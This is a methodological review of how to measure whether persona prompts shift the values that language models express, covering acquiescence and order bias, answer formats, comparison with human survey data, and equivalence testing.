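Rerunning each item with its two options swapped can measure position bias even though the items have no correct answers. Each answer then appears equally often in both positions, so a model with no position bias picks the first option 50% of the time, whatever its values are. The share of items on which the model's chosen answer changes after the swap can also reveal biases that cancel in the average, such as a preference for the first option on some items and the second on others.

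### Agreement bias and reverse-keyed items

Counterbalancing the options does not remove agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, because a model that favors "agree" can choose it wherever it appears. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. In Braun's own experiment, with nearly 38,000 variations of survey-style questions, models instead tended to answer "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found strong biases in current models, toward "yes" in some and "no" in others.

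Psychologists detect agreement bias with reverse-keyed items, where agreeing indicates that the respondent holds the value less strongly. For example, they could pair the moral foundations item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" with "Sexual restraint has no moral worth". A respondent who values chastity should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while one with a strong agreement bias will agree with both.

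Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a formula. The midpoint of the scale is m, the respondent's true level is θ and the bias is b. With k equal to 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones,

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + chance

If F is the average answer to the ordinary items and R is the average answer to the reversed ones, the estimates are

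θ = m + ½ × (F − R)

b = ½ × (F + R) − m

Here is how the calculation works for the two personas on a scale from 0 to 5, with invented ratings:

| Persona | Ordinary item | Reversed item | Estimated value | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 5 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| Student | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The personas differ by four points on the ordinary item. The estimated difference in the value is three points, and the remaining point comes from the widow's greater tendency to agree.

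In April and May 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models at a temperature of zero, including three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. Using a 300-item personality questionnaire, they correlated respondents' ratings of statements that describe a trait (F) with their ratings of statements that describe its opposite (R). If real traits cause most of the differences between respondents, those with a high F should have a low R. The correlations for the five traits were between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models. For example, models that gave higher ratings to statements about being anxious also tended to give higher ratings to statements about being calm.

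Under the formula, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance between respondents, where r is this correlation. That is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people. These figures describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If developers had made all their assistants about equally agreeable, that trait would hardly vary between models, and even a modest bias would account for most of the differences. However, the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the middle of the scale, which would be unexpected if training had made them all highly agreeable.

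The bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the models' answers to different items agreed closely on measures with few or no reversed items, but this agreement fell to about zero on balanced measures. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the average agreement was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

Reversing the response scale for the whole questionnaire did not remove the pattern. Leaving out reversed items that contained a negation hardly changed the correlations, so difficulty with the word "not" does not explain the pattern either. The more capable commercial models had less bias than the open ones, but most still had more than the average person.

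Meyer and colleagues did not test personas or value questionnaires. In a persona study, subtracting one persona's rating from another's cancels any bias that is constant within a model, unless the ratings reach the end of the scale. A persona that changes the bias can still distort the comparison. If the description of an obedient or polite person makes a model agree more with everything, the persona will appear to hold all its values more strongly.

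Neither of the two main value questionnaires can distinguish a general tendency to agree from a real increase in every value. In the full lists that Lee and colleagues printed, all 30 scored moral foundations items and all 57 PVQ-RR items count agreement as more of the value. Centering cannot make the distinction either. Reversed items can, but someone has to write them and check with human respondents that they measure the same value, because denying a value can mean something different from not holding it.

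### What the controls cost

Counterbalancing two options doubles the number of requests. With six unordered options, it takes six versions to put each option in every position and 720 to cover every possible order. An ordered rating scale needs only two versions, forward and reversed, or four if the researcher also swaps the meaning of the labels. Fixes that need fewer requests are less reliable. According to Didenko and colleagues' review, neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes order bias.

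Extra repeats of one prompt do not reduce the error that its wording introduces. Suppose the difference between two personas varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 rating points across wordings and 0.3 across repeats. Twenty repeats of one wording give a standard error of 0.31, and more repeats cannot bring it below 0.30. Using twenty wordings once each takes the same number of requests and gives a standard error of 0.09.

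Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Żatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365. However, the advantage of counterbalancing over repeats can be small. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Didenko and colleagues also review, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers either six times in one order or three times in each order. Its agreement with human judges was 60.9% with the first method and 62.5% with the second.

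Results from a single wording support conclusions only about that wording. Messing treats several paraphrases as a random sample of all the wordings a researcher could have used, so the standard error includes uncertainty from the wordings the study didn't use. Including this uncertainty matters more as a study grows, because adding items doesn't reduce the error from using a single wording. In Messing's studies of safety ratings and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as the wording and the judge model were 53% to 70% too small.

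The sample is valid only if all the paraphrases have the same meaning. Messing requires them to share the task, the answer format and the scoring method. A reversed scale or a forced choice is a different condition, and its results should be reported separately. Qwen3-235B wrote the paraphrases for PERSIST, and two of the researchers checked and improved them.

Small errors in a template can also affect the answers. In the prompt that Williams and colleagues published, the sample answer reads "4: Agree strongly", but the list of options numbers that answer 1 and uses 4 for "Strongly disagree". They used this prompt in every condition, so the error could have affected all of the answers. Using several independently written templates would at least show whether one of them produced unusual answers.

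There is also a case for using a survey's original wording, since researchers have tested it on people. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Ahmad in which returning to the original text cut the noise-to-signal ratio of the least stable item by about a third. But well-known questionnaires may be in a model's training data, so the model could recognize the test and give a familiar answer. Including the original among the wordings lets a researcher check whether its results differ from the others.

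These controls need not make a study more expensive. With the same number of requests, Costa and colleagues could have replaced their ten repeats with one answer to each of ten versions, made from five wordings in two option orders. Every persona would have to receive the same ten versions. A second answer for a small part of the table would be enough to estimate the remaining chance variation.

### Ratings, choices and free text

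A model can express a value by rating a statement, choosing between two actions or writing advice. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats using 5,144 situations and 35 configurations of open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each model rated every proposed response separately, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own answer to the situation. It also filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. For each format, *STONIC* ranked Schwartz's ten values by how strongly the model expressed them. The table shows how well these rankings agreed within a model.

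| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free text | 0.04 |

The first three figures come from the 17 configurations with complete data, and the last from 14. Many of the others, especially models without chat training, failed to answer in the required form.

A model's value rankings can differ with the answer format. For example, GLM-4.7's top two values were Stimulation and Benevolence in ratings, Self-Direction and Benevolence in choices, and Security and Achievement in free text.

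Ratings predicted individual choices to some extent. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The effect passed all the study's checks in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data. Option position also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test. The share of choices going to the first option ranged from 39% to 66%. Ten configurations favored the first option and eight the second, so averaging over models would hide most of this bias.

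The correlations with free text are low partly because free text is hard to score. One automatic scorer found no value in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly every answer. Human annotators agreed with one another only moderately. Because of the gaps in scoring, no configuration met the study's standard for showing that ratings and free text express the same values. The questionnaire's portraits also describe different content from the situations, so the 0.04 can't be used to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

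STONIC assigned no personas, so it does not show whether a dimension that stays the same across personas in one format changes in another. Two formats could rank a model's values differently and still each give the same ranking under every persona. But because the formats agreed only weakly, a result from one cannot replace a test in another. If a model's Fairness ratings stay the same across personas, those ratings can be called persona-invariant, but whether its advice to a user about a dispute at work also stays the same would need a separate test.

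A dimension can also stay nearly constant in ratings but appear to move in choices, because a choice depends on the competing dimension too. Suppose the model rates Fairness 4.4 as the widow and 4.5 as the student, but rates Ingroup 4.0 as the widow and 2.0 as the student. It then has to choose between a fair action and a loyal one, and each point by which its Fairness rating exceeds its Ingroup rating adds 1 to the log odds of choosing the fair action. The model chooses the fair action 60% of the time as the widow and 92% as the student.

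Lee and colleagues considered whether forcing a model to pick one option could have created the consistency they found. They compared the ranking of the values with and without personas and reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Both conditions used the same forced format, so the comparison cannot show what the format contributes. A better check would have the model rate the values and choose between them under the same personas, with the options shown in both orders. It would include choices between two values whose ratings barely moved, such as Harm and Fairness. If the model's preference between those two changed with the persona, the ratings would have missed a real effect.

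## Human survey answers as the yardstick for persona effects

Judging whether a persona effect is too large or too small requires comparing it with the difference between the people the personas describe. Suppose a model's Purity score is 2.5 points higher when it plays the devout widow than when it plays the atheist student. The model exaggerates the difference if real devout widows and atheist students differ by half a point, and understates it if they differ by four points. The same model can exaggerate differences on some questions and understate them on others.

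*Answering the persona, not the person*, by Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès, makes this comparison person by person. In October 2026, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini personas copied from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and their answers to the 21 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The models then answered 15 attitude questions, one per prompt, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. The respondents had answered the same questions in the survey.

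Suchecki and Florès used regression to predict the answers to each question from the 31 attributes, separately for people and for each model. They tested the predictions on respondents left out of the fit. The resulting R², the share of the variance in answers that the attributes predict, averaged 0.192 for people, 0.695 for Gemini and 0.731 for GPT-5-mini. They call this over-determination because the attributes determine the models' answers far more strongly than people's.

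### Two denominators

R² divides by the variance of the model's own answers, so it can be high even when those answers hardly vary. The second measure uses the variance of people's answers as the denominator for everyone:

absolute explained variance = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

Three of the 15 questions show how the two measures come apart.

| Question | Model | R² | Variance relative to people's | Absolute explained variance | Same for people |
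|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are people mostly helpful? | Gemini | 0.640 | 1.099 | 0.703 | 0.149 |
| Are people mostly helpful? | GPT-5-mini | 0.760 | 0.494 | 0.375 | 0.149 |
| Should children learn obedience? | Gemini | 0.778 | 1.568 | 1.220 | 0.228 |
| Should children learn obedience? | GPT-5-mini | 0.814 | 1.494 | 1.217 | 0.228 |
| How interested are you in politics? | Gemini | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.100 | 0.208 |
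| How interested are you in politics? | GPT-5-mini | 0.410 | 0.132 | 0.054 | 0.208 |

On helpfulness, the persona predicts more of GPT-5-mini's variance than of Gemini's, but GPT-5-mini's answers vary less than half as much. Multiplying the two columns reverses the order of the models. The same happens on average over all 15 questions, where absolute explained variance is 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times the human 0.192. (Multiplying the average R² by the average relative variance gives slightly lower figures, 0.606 and 0.450, because the published ones are averages of the 15 separate products.)

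The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model reacts too much or too little. By R², GPT-5-mini's interest in politics depends on the persona about twice as strongly as people's does, but in absolute terms the persona produces only a quarter as much variation. The model answered "Quite interested" for 89% of the personas, compared with 33% of people, so the persona only affected which few got a different answer. On obedience, by contrast, the persona alone produced more variation than all the causes of people's answers combined.

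Absolute explained variance is better than R² for judging whether a value moves too much, and it is less sensitive to noise in people's answers. Noise lowers the human R², but it doesn't affect the ratios of 3.2 and 2.4, because both figures in each ratio are divided by the same human variance. Suchecki and Florès calculate, however, that more than three quarters of the variance in a typical human answer would have to be noise to close the R² gap for GPT-5-mini.

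To check whether the personas differ in the way that people do, which neither measure shows, the researchers also used the regression fitted to people to estimate the average human answer for each profile. On obedience, GPT-5-mini's answers correlated with these averages at 0.522. Squaring that and multiplying by the model's relative variance gives 0.522² × 1.494, or about 0.41. So a third of the 1.217 follows the human pattern, and the rest comes from differences between personas that the regression doesn't find in people. On life satisfaction, the same calculation gives 0.32 out of 0.411, or nearly 80%.

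### The persona attributes that models rely on

Much of the excess comes from persona attributes that are close in meaning to the question. For the question about obedience, the rating of how much a person values following rules contributed 67% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini and 39% in Gemini, but only 10% in people, whose country was the best predictor of their answer. Across all 15 questions, the 21 value items contributed 70% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini, 53% in Gemini and 37% in people.

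This resembles the study in which a description of ADHD symptoms nearly supplied the answers to an ADHD questionnaire. The prompt may have strengthened the effect, because it always listed the values right before the question. A persona with only an age, a job and a religion might have much less influence on the answers.

To test whether GPT-5-mini used these attributes, Suchecki and Florès deleted the three most influential ones for each question from 1,000 of the personas. Absolute explained variance fell from 0.427 to 0.230. It also fell, to 0.219, when they kept the three lines but replaced their contents with "not recorded", so the shorter prompt was not the main cause.

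After the deletion, the model made up for part of the loss by relying more on the other 28 attributes. They explained 0.230, up from 0.184 when the model saw the full persona. This recovered (0.230 − 0.184)/(0.427 − 0.184), or 19%, of the loss. When the researchers removed only the most influential attribute in an earlier run, the second most influential became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions.

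With less information, the model gave less varied answers, and the most common option's share rose from 45% to 55%. The effect also differed a lot between questions. The deletion removed about 90% of the explained variance on loyalty to the country's leaders, but explained variance rose by 15% and 26% on the two immigration questions, as a liking for new experiences became the leading attribute. The size of a persona effect measured with one set of attributes is therefore a poor guide to its size with another.

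### Independent patterns and repeated answers

Over-determination also shows up in how the answers to different questions go together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which counts the effective number of independent patterns in a set of answers. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, each of which is the variance along one pattern:

participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

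Three unrelated questions have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, so the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares is 9/3 = 3. If the questions are partly correlated, with eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, this ratio falls to 9/4.5 = 2. For the 15 survey questions, it was 9.67 for people, 5.31 for GPT-5-mini and 5.03 for Gemini. A synthetic respondent's answers are therefore easier to predict from one another than a real person's.

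Part of this gap is probably noise. Random variation weakens the correlations between questions, which raises the participation ratio, and the published figures don't correct for it. Ahn and colleagues found 38.8% noise in other survey data. If every question here had that much, and the noise on each were unrelated, removing it would lower the human ratio to about 6.1. Removing GPT-5-mini's own noise would lower its ratio to about 4.1. Gemini ran at a temperature of zero, so its 5.0 would hardly change. People would still have more independent patterns than the models, but not nearly twice as many.

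Repeating the prompt does not restore the missing variety either. GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for 1,000 personas, and the within-persona variance averaged 0.098 in units of human variance. The variance among people with the same attributes is 0.808 in those units, about eight times as much. The variation between repeats is also of a different kind because it arises by chance, whereas two people of the same age and education may disagree about immigration for years.

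### The spread of a perfect predictor

A simulation can have too little spread without making any mistake about the average person. The variance of people's answers splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the average answers of different profiles + average variance within a profile

A perfect predictor that always gave a profile's average answer would show only the variance between profiles. With the 31 attributes above, that is about 19% of the human variance, so the predictor's standard deviation would be √0.192 ≈ 0.44 times the human one. To match the full human spread, a model has to give different answers for people with the same profile, and it can only guess which person gave which answer.

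*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured the trade-off between predicting individual answers accurately and preserving their spread, using 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. Dispersion retention is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, calculated for each country and question and then averaged. Always choosing a country's most common answer was right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model, but had a dispersion retention of zero. The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 70B trained on other questions from the survey, was right 57.9% of the time and had a dispersion retention of 0.50. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60 on dispersion retention, GPT-5.4-mini 0.65 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.87.

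A retention of 0.50 is too low if the aim is to reproduce a population, but it could be about right for predicting each profile's average answer. The 0.44 above comes from different questions and more detailed personas, so it is only a rough guide to the right spread here. The attainable spread also differs by country. The trained Tulu model retained 0.70 to 0.87 in the Western countries but only 0.11 in Nigeria, which is hard to explain unless Nigerians' profiles predict their answers unusually badly.

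After removing each model's average bias, Suchecki and Florès found that its answers were closer than people's own answers to the average for the profile. The mean squared distances were 0.434 for GPT-5-mini, 0.587 for Gemini and 0.808 for people. This result calls for similar caution, because a model that ignored the persona and always gave the overall average would score about 0.2, lower than any of these. The correlations are more convincing evidence that the models follow the human pattern. Gemini's answers correlated with the profile averages at 0.586 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.549, compared with 0.436 for people's own answers. The correlations with the answers of the particular person described were only 0.279 for Gemini and 0.259 for GPT-5-mini.

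Ziaei also followed one family of models through post-training. The results are historical, since Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 date from 2024.

| Stage | Correct answers | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After imitating example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After learning from preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |

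The first stage removed half of the spread but barely improved accuracy. Some of the drop in spread may have occurred because the original model had no chat format and received the questions as plain text. All the models ran at a temperature of zero, so the spread within a country came from differences between the personas, not random sampling. Raising the temperature to 1 did not restore the spread in two models trained on the survey. In the Tulu model, it changed only 3.7% of the answers.

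Zhou and colleagues found that post-training can make a persona's effect on the log odds several times larger. They used different models and prompts, but their finding and this result could both be true even of the same model. If post-training makes a model assign much more probability to one option, a persona can have a larger effect on the log odds and still change fewer answers.

### Models that predict questions instead of people

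A simulation may predict survey answers accurately while capturing little about the individual people. Suppose Anna rates two statements 5 and 1, while Ben rates both 3. The average ratings are 4 and 2. A model that predicts 4 and 2 for both people is never off by more than a point, and its predictions correlate with the four ratings at 0.71, but it doesn't distinguish Anna from Ben.

Ahn and colleagues call models with this weakness item-mean surrogates. In all four data sets they tested, the average answer of the other participants predicted a person's answers more accurately than the model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the largest comparison of persona types, GPT-4.1 received each person's detailed survey record. Its average predictions for 133 questions correlated with the human averages at 0.77. After the researchers subtracted each question's human average from both the answers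 and the predictions, the model explained only 4.4% of the remaining variance. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained 2.2% to 3.4%.

No predictor can explain noise, so these figures should be compared with a ceiling below 100%. Noise accounts for an estimated 38.8%, so a predictor could explain at most 61.2%. The model tested on the people used for that estimate explained 5.3%, or about 9% of that maximum.

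Most of this stable part is specific to the question, like the difference between Anna and Ben, who both average 3. A study of value dimensions looks for the same kind of difference, such as a persona that raises Purity without changing Fairness. The model recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those reactions, so the information exists, although a persona may not contain it. Recovery was much better on ten questions about policy support than on most others, where it was close to zero.

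If the same 61.2% applied to the European survey, the persona would explain about 19% of the human variance there, another 42% would be stable but missing from the persona, and 39% would be noise. A simulation of particular people falls short mainly because it lacks the stable 42%, which added randomness cannot supply.

Training a model on human answers can bring the spread of its predictions closer to the human spread without better capturing how individual people differ. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific differences it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance. Matching human variance is therefore weak evidence that a persona effect is realistic, and a study also has to check whether the personas that give high answers correspond to the people who gave them.

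### Demographic differences in ratings and in replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, made that check for Schwartz's ten values. They used eight one-line personas in four opposing pairs: male and female, aged 20 to 39 and over 80, right-wing and left-wing, and with and without a university education. The human comparison data came from 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. They tested seven open models: two from 2024 (Qwen2.5 7B and 72B) and five from 2025 (Gemma 3 27B, two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models).

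The researchers measured each model's values in two ways. One was the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in its 40-item and 21-item forms. The other used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked many of the replies to particular values by asking people how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A value's score is the average log probability that the model gives to its replies:

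score = average over requests of (average of log P(reply | request) over the replies linked to the value)

After centering all the profiles, Song and colleagues calculated two sets of shifts:

model shift = value score with the persona − value score without it

human shift = average score in the group − average score in the whole sample

They compared the two sets of shifts by cosine, which is 1 when the ten shifts have the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. They also counted how many of the 80 shifts (eight personas by ten values) went in the same direction in models and people. Log probabilities and ratings have different units, so to compare sizes they divided the average absolute shift by the standard deviation of the ten values in the profile without a persona.

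| Measure | Average cosine with people | Same direction as people | Relative size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-item questionnaire | 0.60 | 62 of 80 | 0.67 |
| 21-item questionnaire | 0.47 | 55 of 80 | 0.71 |
| Probabilities of replies | −0.03 | 40 of 80 | 0.37 |
| People | – | – | 0.20 |

The personas mostly shifted the right values in the right direction in the questionnaires, but more than three times too far. The direction of the shifts in reply probabilities was no better than chance. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models express the values of a demographic group. They suggest that models can infer what a questionnaire item measures, while an ordinary request gives few clues about which values are involved.

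The shifts in reply probabilities are less random than the average cosine suggests. Their cosine with the human differences was −0.59 for the male persona and +0.62 for the female one, and −0.69 for the right-wing persona and +0.65 for the left-wing one. The published shifts for each value show why the signs are opposite. Both personas in a pair moved the probabilities in nearly the same way, usually towards Benevolence and Universalism, whereas the human groups differ from the overall average in opposite directions. This again appears to be a general effect of role-play, much the same for any persona.

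Comparing the two personas in a pair with each other removes this shared effect. The first two columns of figures below show this comparison for the published questionnaire shifts. The same calculation isn't possible for the reply shifts because the researchers rescaled them all to the same length, so the last column gives only the cosine between the two personas' reply shifts.

| Pair | Cosine with the human difference, 40-item form | Size relative to the human difference | Cosine between the two personas' reply shifts |
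|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 0.66 | 3.2 times | 0.92 |
| Aged 20–39 and over 80 | 0.95 | 2.4 times | 0.86 |
| Right-wing and left-wing | 0.86 | 13 times | 0.93 |
| Below university and university | 0.48 | 1.0 times | 0.89 |

The politics personas exaggerate human differences by far the most. The right-wing persona raised Power by 2.13 points, compared with 0.06 among right-wing respondents, and lowered Universalism by 2.47, compared with 0.12. Part of the gap arises because the human groups include people who lean only slightly left or right, while the prompt tells the model that it considers itself right-wing.

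The overall difference between the two education personas is close to the human one, but only because errors on individual values offset each other. The difference in Achievement was about four times the human one (0.34 points against 0.08), and the difference in Self-Direction was less than a third of it (0.07 against 0.25). The difference in Security was in the opposite direction from the human one. A single ratio for a persona therefore isn't enough, and each value should be compared with human answers separately.

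### When people are the wrong standard

An obvious objection to all of these comparisons is that how people differ is no standard for how a model should behave. Even if right-wing and left-wing Europeans differ on Universalism, an assistant should not necessarily show less concern for other people's welfare when a user mentions voting for the right. Yet by the human yardstick, an assistant whose values ignored the user's politics would score as too insensitive. A novelist might have the opposite objection and want characters who differ much more than survey respondents do.

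The reply is that human survey answers are a yardstick only for claims about simulation. Someone who says that a model's answers can stand in for those of Polish nurses has to compare them with the nurses' own. Suchecki and Florès draw conclusions only about synthetic survey respondents. Their result on political interest is a defect in a simulated electorate, where a fifth of people should have no interest in politics, but it is not a fault in an assistant.

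Human answers can still provide a unit of measurement when the model isn't meant to match them. A shift of 0.2 points on a six-point scale is hard to judge by itself, but easier if the reader knows that it equals, for example, half the difference between the youngest and oldest adults in a survey. An assistant's developer could report shifts as fractions of that difference and still aim for no shift at all.

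## Deciding which dimensions are fixed and which move

A developer who wants a model's values not to shift at all can't confirm this with an ordinary significance test. A non-significant result means only that chance could explain the observed difference, and a small or noisy study can easily miss a real shift. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who answered questionnaires about their work. For a typical demographic comparison among the employees, the sample could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.45 standard deviations. It would often have missed a real gender difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that men and women answer alike.

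### Equivalence tests and the four labels

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, for example 0.3 scale points, and assumes that the persona changes the score by at least that much unless the data rule it out. This takes two tests, one to rule out a rise of 0.3 or more and one to rule out a fall of 0.3 or more. If each uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

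| 90% interval for the change | Label |
|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.2 | Fixed |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Fixed, with a small real shift |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Moves |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Moves |
| −0.4 to 0.6 | Undecided |

A dimension is fixed if it is persona-invariant, and it moves if it is persona-sensitive and the change also exceeds the effect of rewording the prompt. The third row shows that the score changed, but not that it changed by more than the 0.3 margin. A researcher who cares only about practically important changes should require the whole interval to lie beyond the margin, which would leave that row undecided.

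The fourth label, "not measurable", is for answers that carry no information about the value. The researcher has to check for this first, because a model that gives the same digit to every item produces a very narrow interval around zero and passes the equivalence test easily.

A difference can be real and still too small to matter, as in the second row. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated two systems on a five-point scale. The interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but is within the margin of 0.25. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models showed a detectable difference, but none was larger than 4.8 points. The study left out models that failed nearly every puzzle, since equally bad scores in both languages would have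 counted as equivalence.

The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the gaps that mattered for choosing a model were 30 to 48. Both also reported other margins, so readers can apply a different standard. For personas, a fraction of the difference between the human groups is a natural choice.

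A model that uses less of the scale can more easily stay within a margin set in scale points. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, the standard deviation within one respondent's answers was 1.19 for people and 0.79 for models. A margin of 0.3 points is about 25% of the standard deviation for people and 38% of that for models.

Labeling a dimension "fixed" takes a lot of data. If a persona has no effect on a dimension, the standard error must be about 0.10, a third of the margin, for the dimension to have an 80% chance of passing. If the claim is meant to cover similar items as well as the six on the moral foundations questionnaire, the persona's effect can vary between items with a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points, and many dimensions will end up undecided.

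### Ceilings, refusals and range scores

A dimension can look fixed because its ratings are already at the top of the scale. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave gpt-oss-20B, a 2025 model, a persona for each of the 93,312 combinations of ten cultural traits, such as religiosity and national pride. As each persona, the model answered a newer moral foundations questionnaire, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, renames Harm as Care, and splits Fairness into Equality and Proportionality (rewards in line with contribution). The published table divides the personas into 18 overlapping groups for Care, and in 16 of them at least half of the personas rated every Care item 5.

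Counting only the personas that score above a cut-off can hide a change among those below it. The average Equality score was 1.81 among materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and 2.76 among postmaterialists, who put self-expression first. The share scoring 4 or more was low in both groups, at 0.1% and 4.4% respectively, so Equality looks fixed by that measure.

Refusals are a problem when they depend on the persona. If a model refuses a tenth of the items and the rest average 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, the full average could be anywhere from 4.05 to 4.55, depending on the missing answers. That range is wider than the 0.3 margin. With a refusal rate of 1%, like the average share of invalid answers that Weeber and colleagues excluded, the range is only 0.05. The model that scores the answers can also refuse. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights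 Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge of other models' replies, but it refused more than half the time, so they used GPT-4.1.

Samway and colleagues define steerability as a model's highest average score minus its lowest across the prompts. This range is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of personas even if none of them has any effect. With a standard error of 0.1 per persona, the expected range is:

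| Number of personas | Expected range from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

With 100 personas, noise alone would make a fixed dimension appear to move by half a point. Samway and colleagues used the same few prompts for every model, so their ranges can be compared with one another but not with ranges from a study of 100 personas. A standard deviation corrected for noise does not have this problem.

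### Testing many dimensions at once

A study of ten dimensions and 50 personas makes 500 comparisons. If no persona had any effect, about 25 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Samway and colleagues did this across 11 models, which gave a threshold of 0.0045. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

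If a dimension is called fixed whenever its change is not significant, a stricter correction for multiple comparisons makes more dimensions appear fixed. With equivalence tests, a stricter correction makes it harder to classify a dimension as either fixed or moving, so more dimensions are left undecided. *NOLLI* applied Holm's method to its equivalence tests for this reason.

A claim that a dimension is fixed across all ten personas needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because every persona must pass the test. For the same reason, the claim needs precise data. If each persona has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

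### Shuffled labels and resampled items

Shuffling the persona labels, which helps to correct mutual information for noise, can also test whether the personas have any effect. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the answers to each item, keeping the wording and option order the same, and recalculates the score. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a score at least as high as the real one. The method works for almost any score, including a range.

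A permutation test has to shuffle the units that the claim compares. To test whether religion matters, the researcher has to shuffle the religious and non-religious labels between whole personas, because answers from the same persona are not independent. With three religious and three non-religious personas, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping every label gives a difference of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Six personas can therefore never produce a significant result at the 0.05 level, while eight, split evenly, can reach 2/70, or 0.03.

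Passing a shuffle test may establish very little. Zhou and colleagues measured how training multiplies the effect of each persona attribute, then tested whether one model's multipliers predict another's. Between Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1, the real multipliers predicted better than shuffled ones, so they contained some information about the attributes. But they did not predict significantly better than a single multiplier for all attributes. Failing a shuffle test is only a non-significant result, so the test can support the claim that a dimension moves but never the claim that it is fixed.

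The interval for an equivalence test can come from the resampling method that Kaplan applied to questions. A persona study can resample the personas, the items or both, and this choice can change how a dimension is labelled. Suppose the mean scores of 40 religious and 40 non-religious personas differ by 0.05 points on a six-item dimension. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the effect of religion varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5.

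| What the computer resamples | Standard error | 90% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas only | 0.13 | −0.17 to 0.27 | Fixed |
| Personas and items | 0.24 | −0.35 to 0.45 | Undecided |

The first interval supports a claim about these six items, and the second supports a claim about the value they represent. With so few items, resampling underestimates the part of the standard error that comes from differences between items by about 9%, so even the second interval is slightly too narrow.

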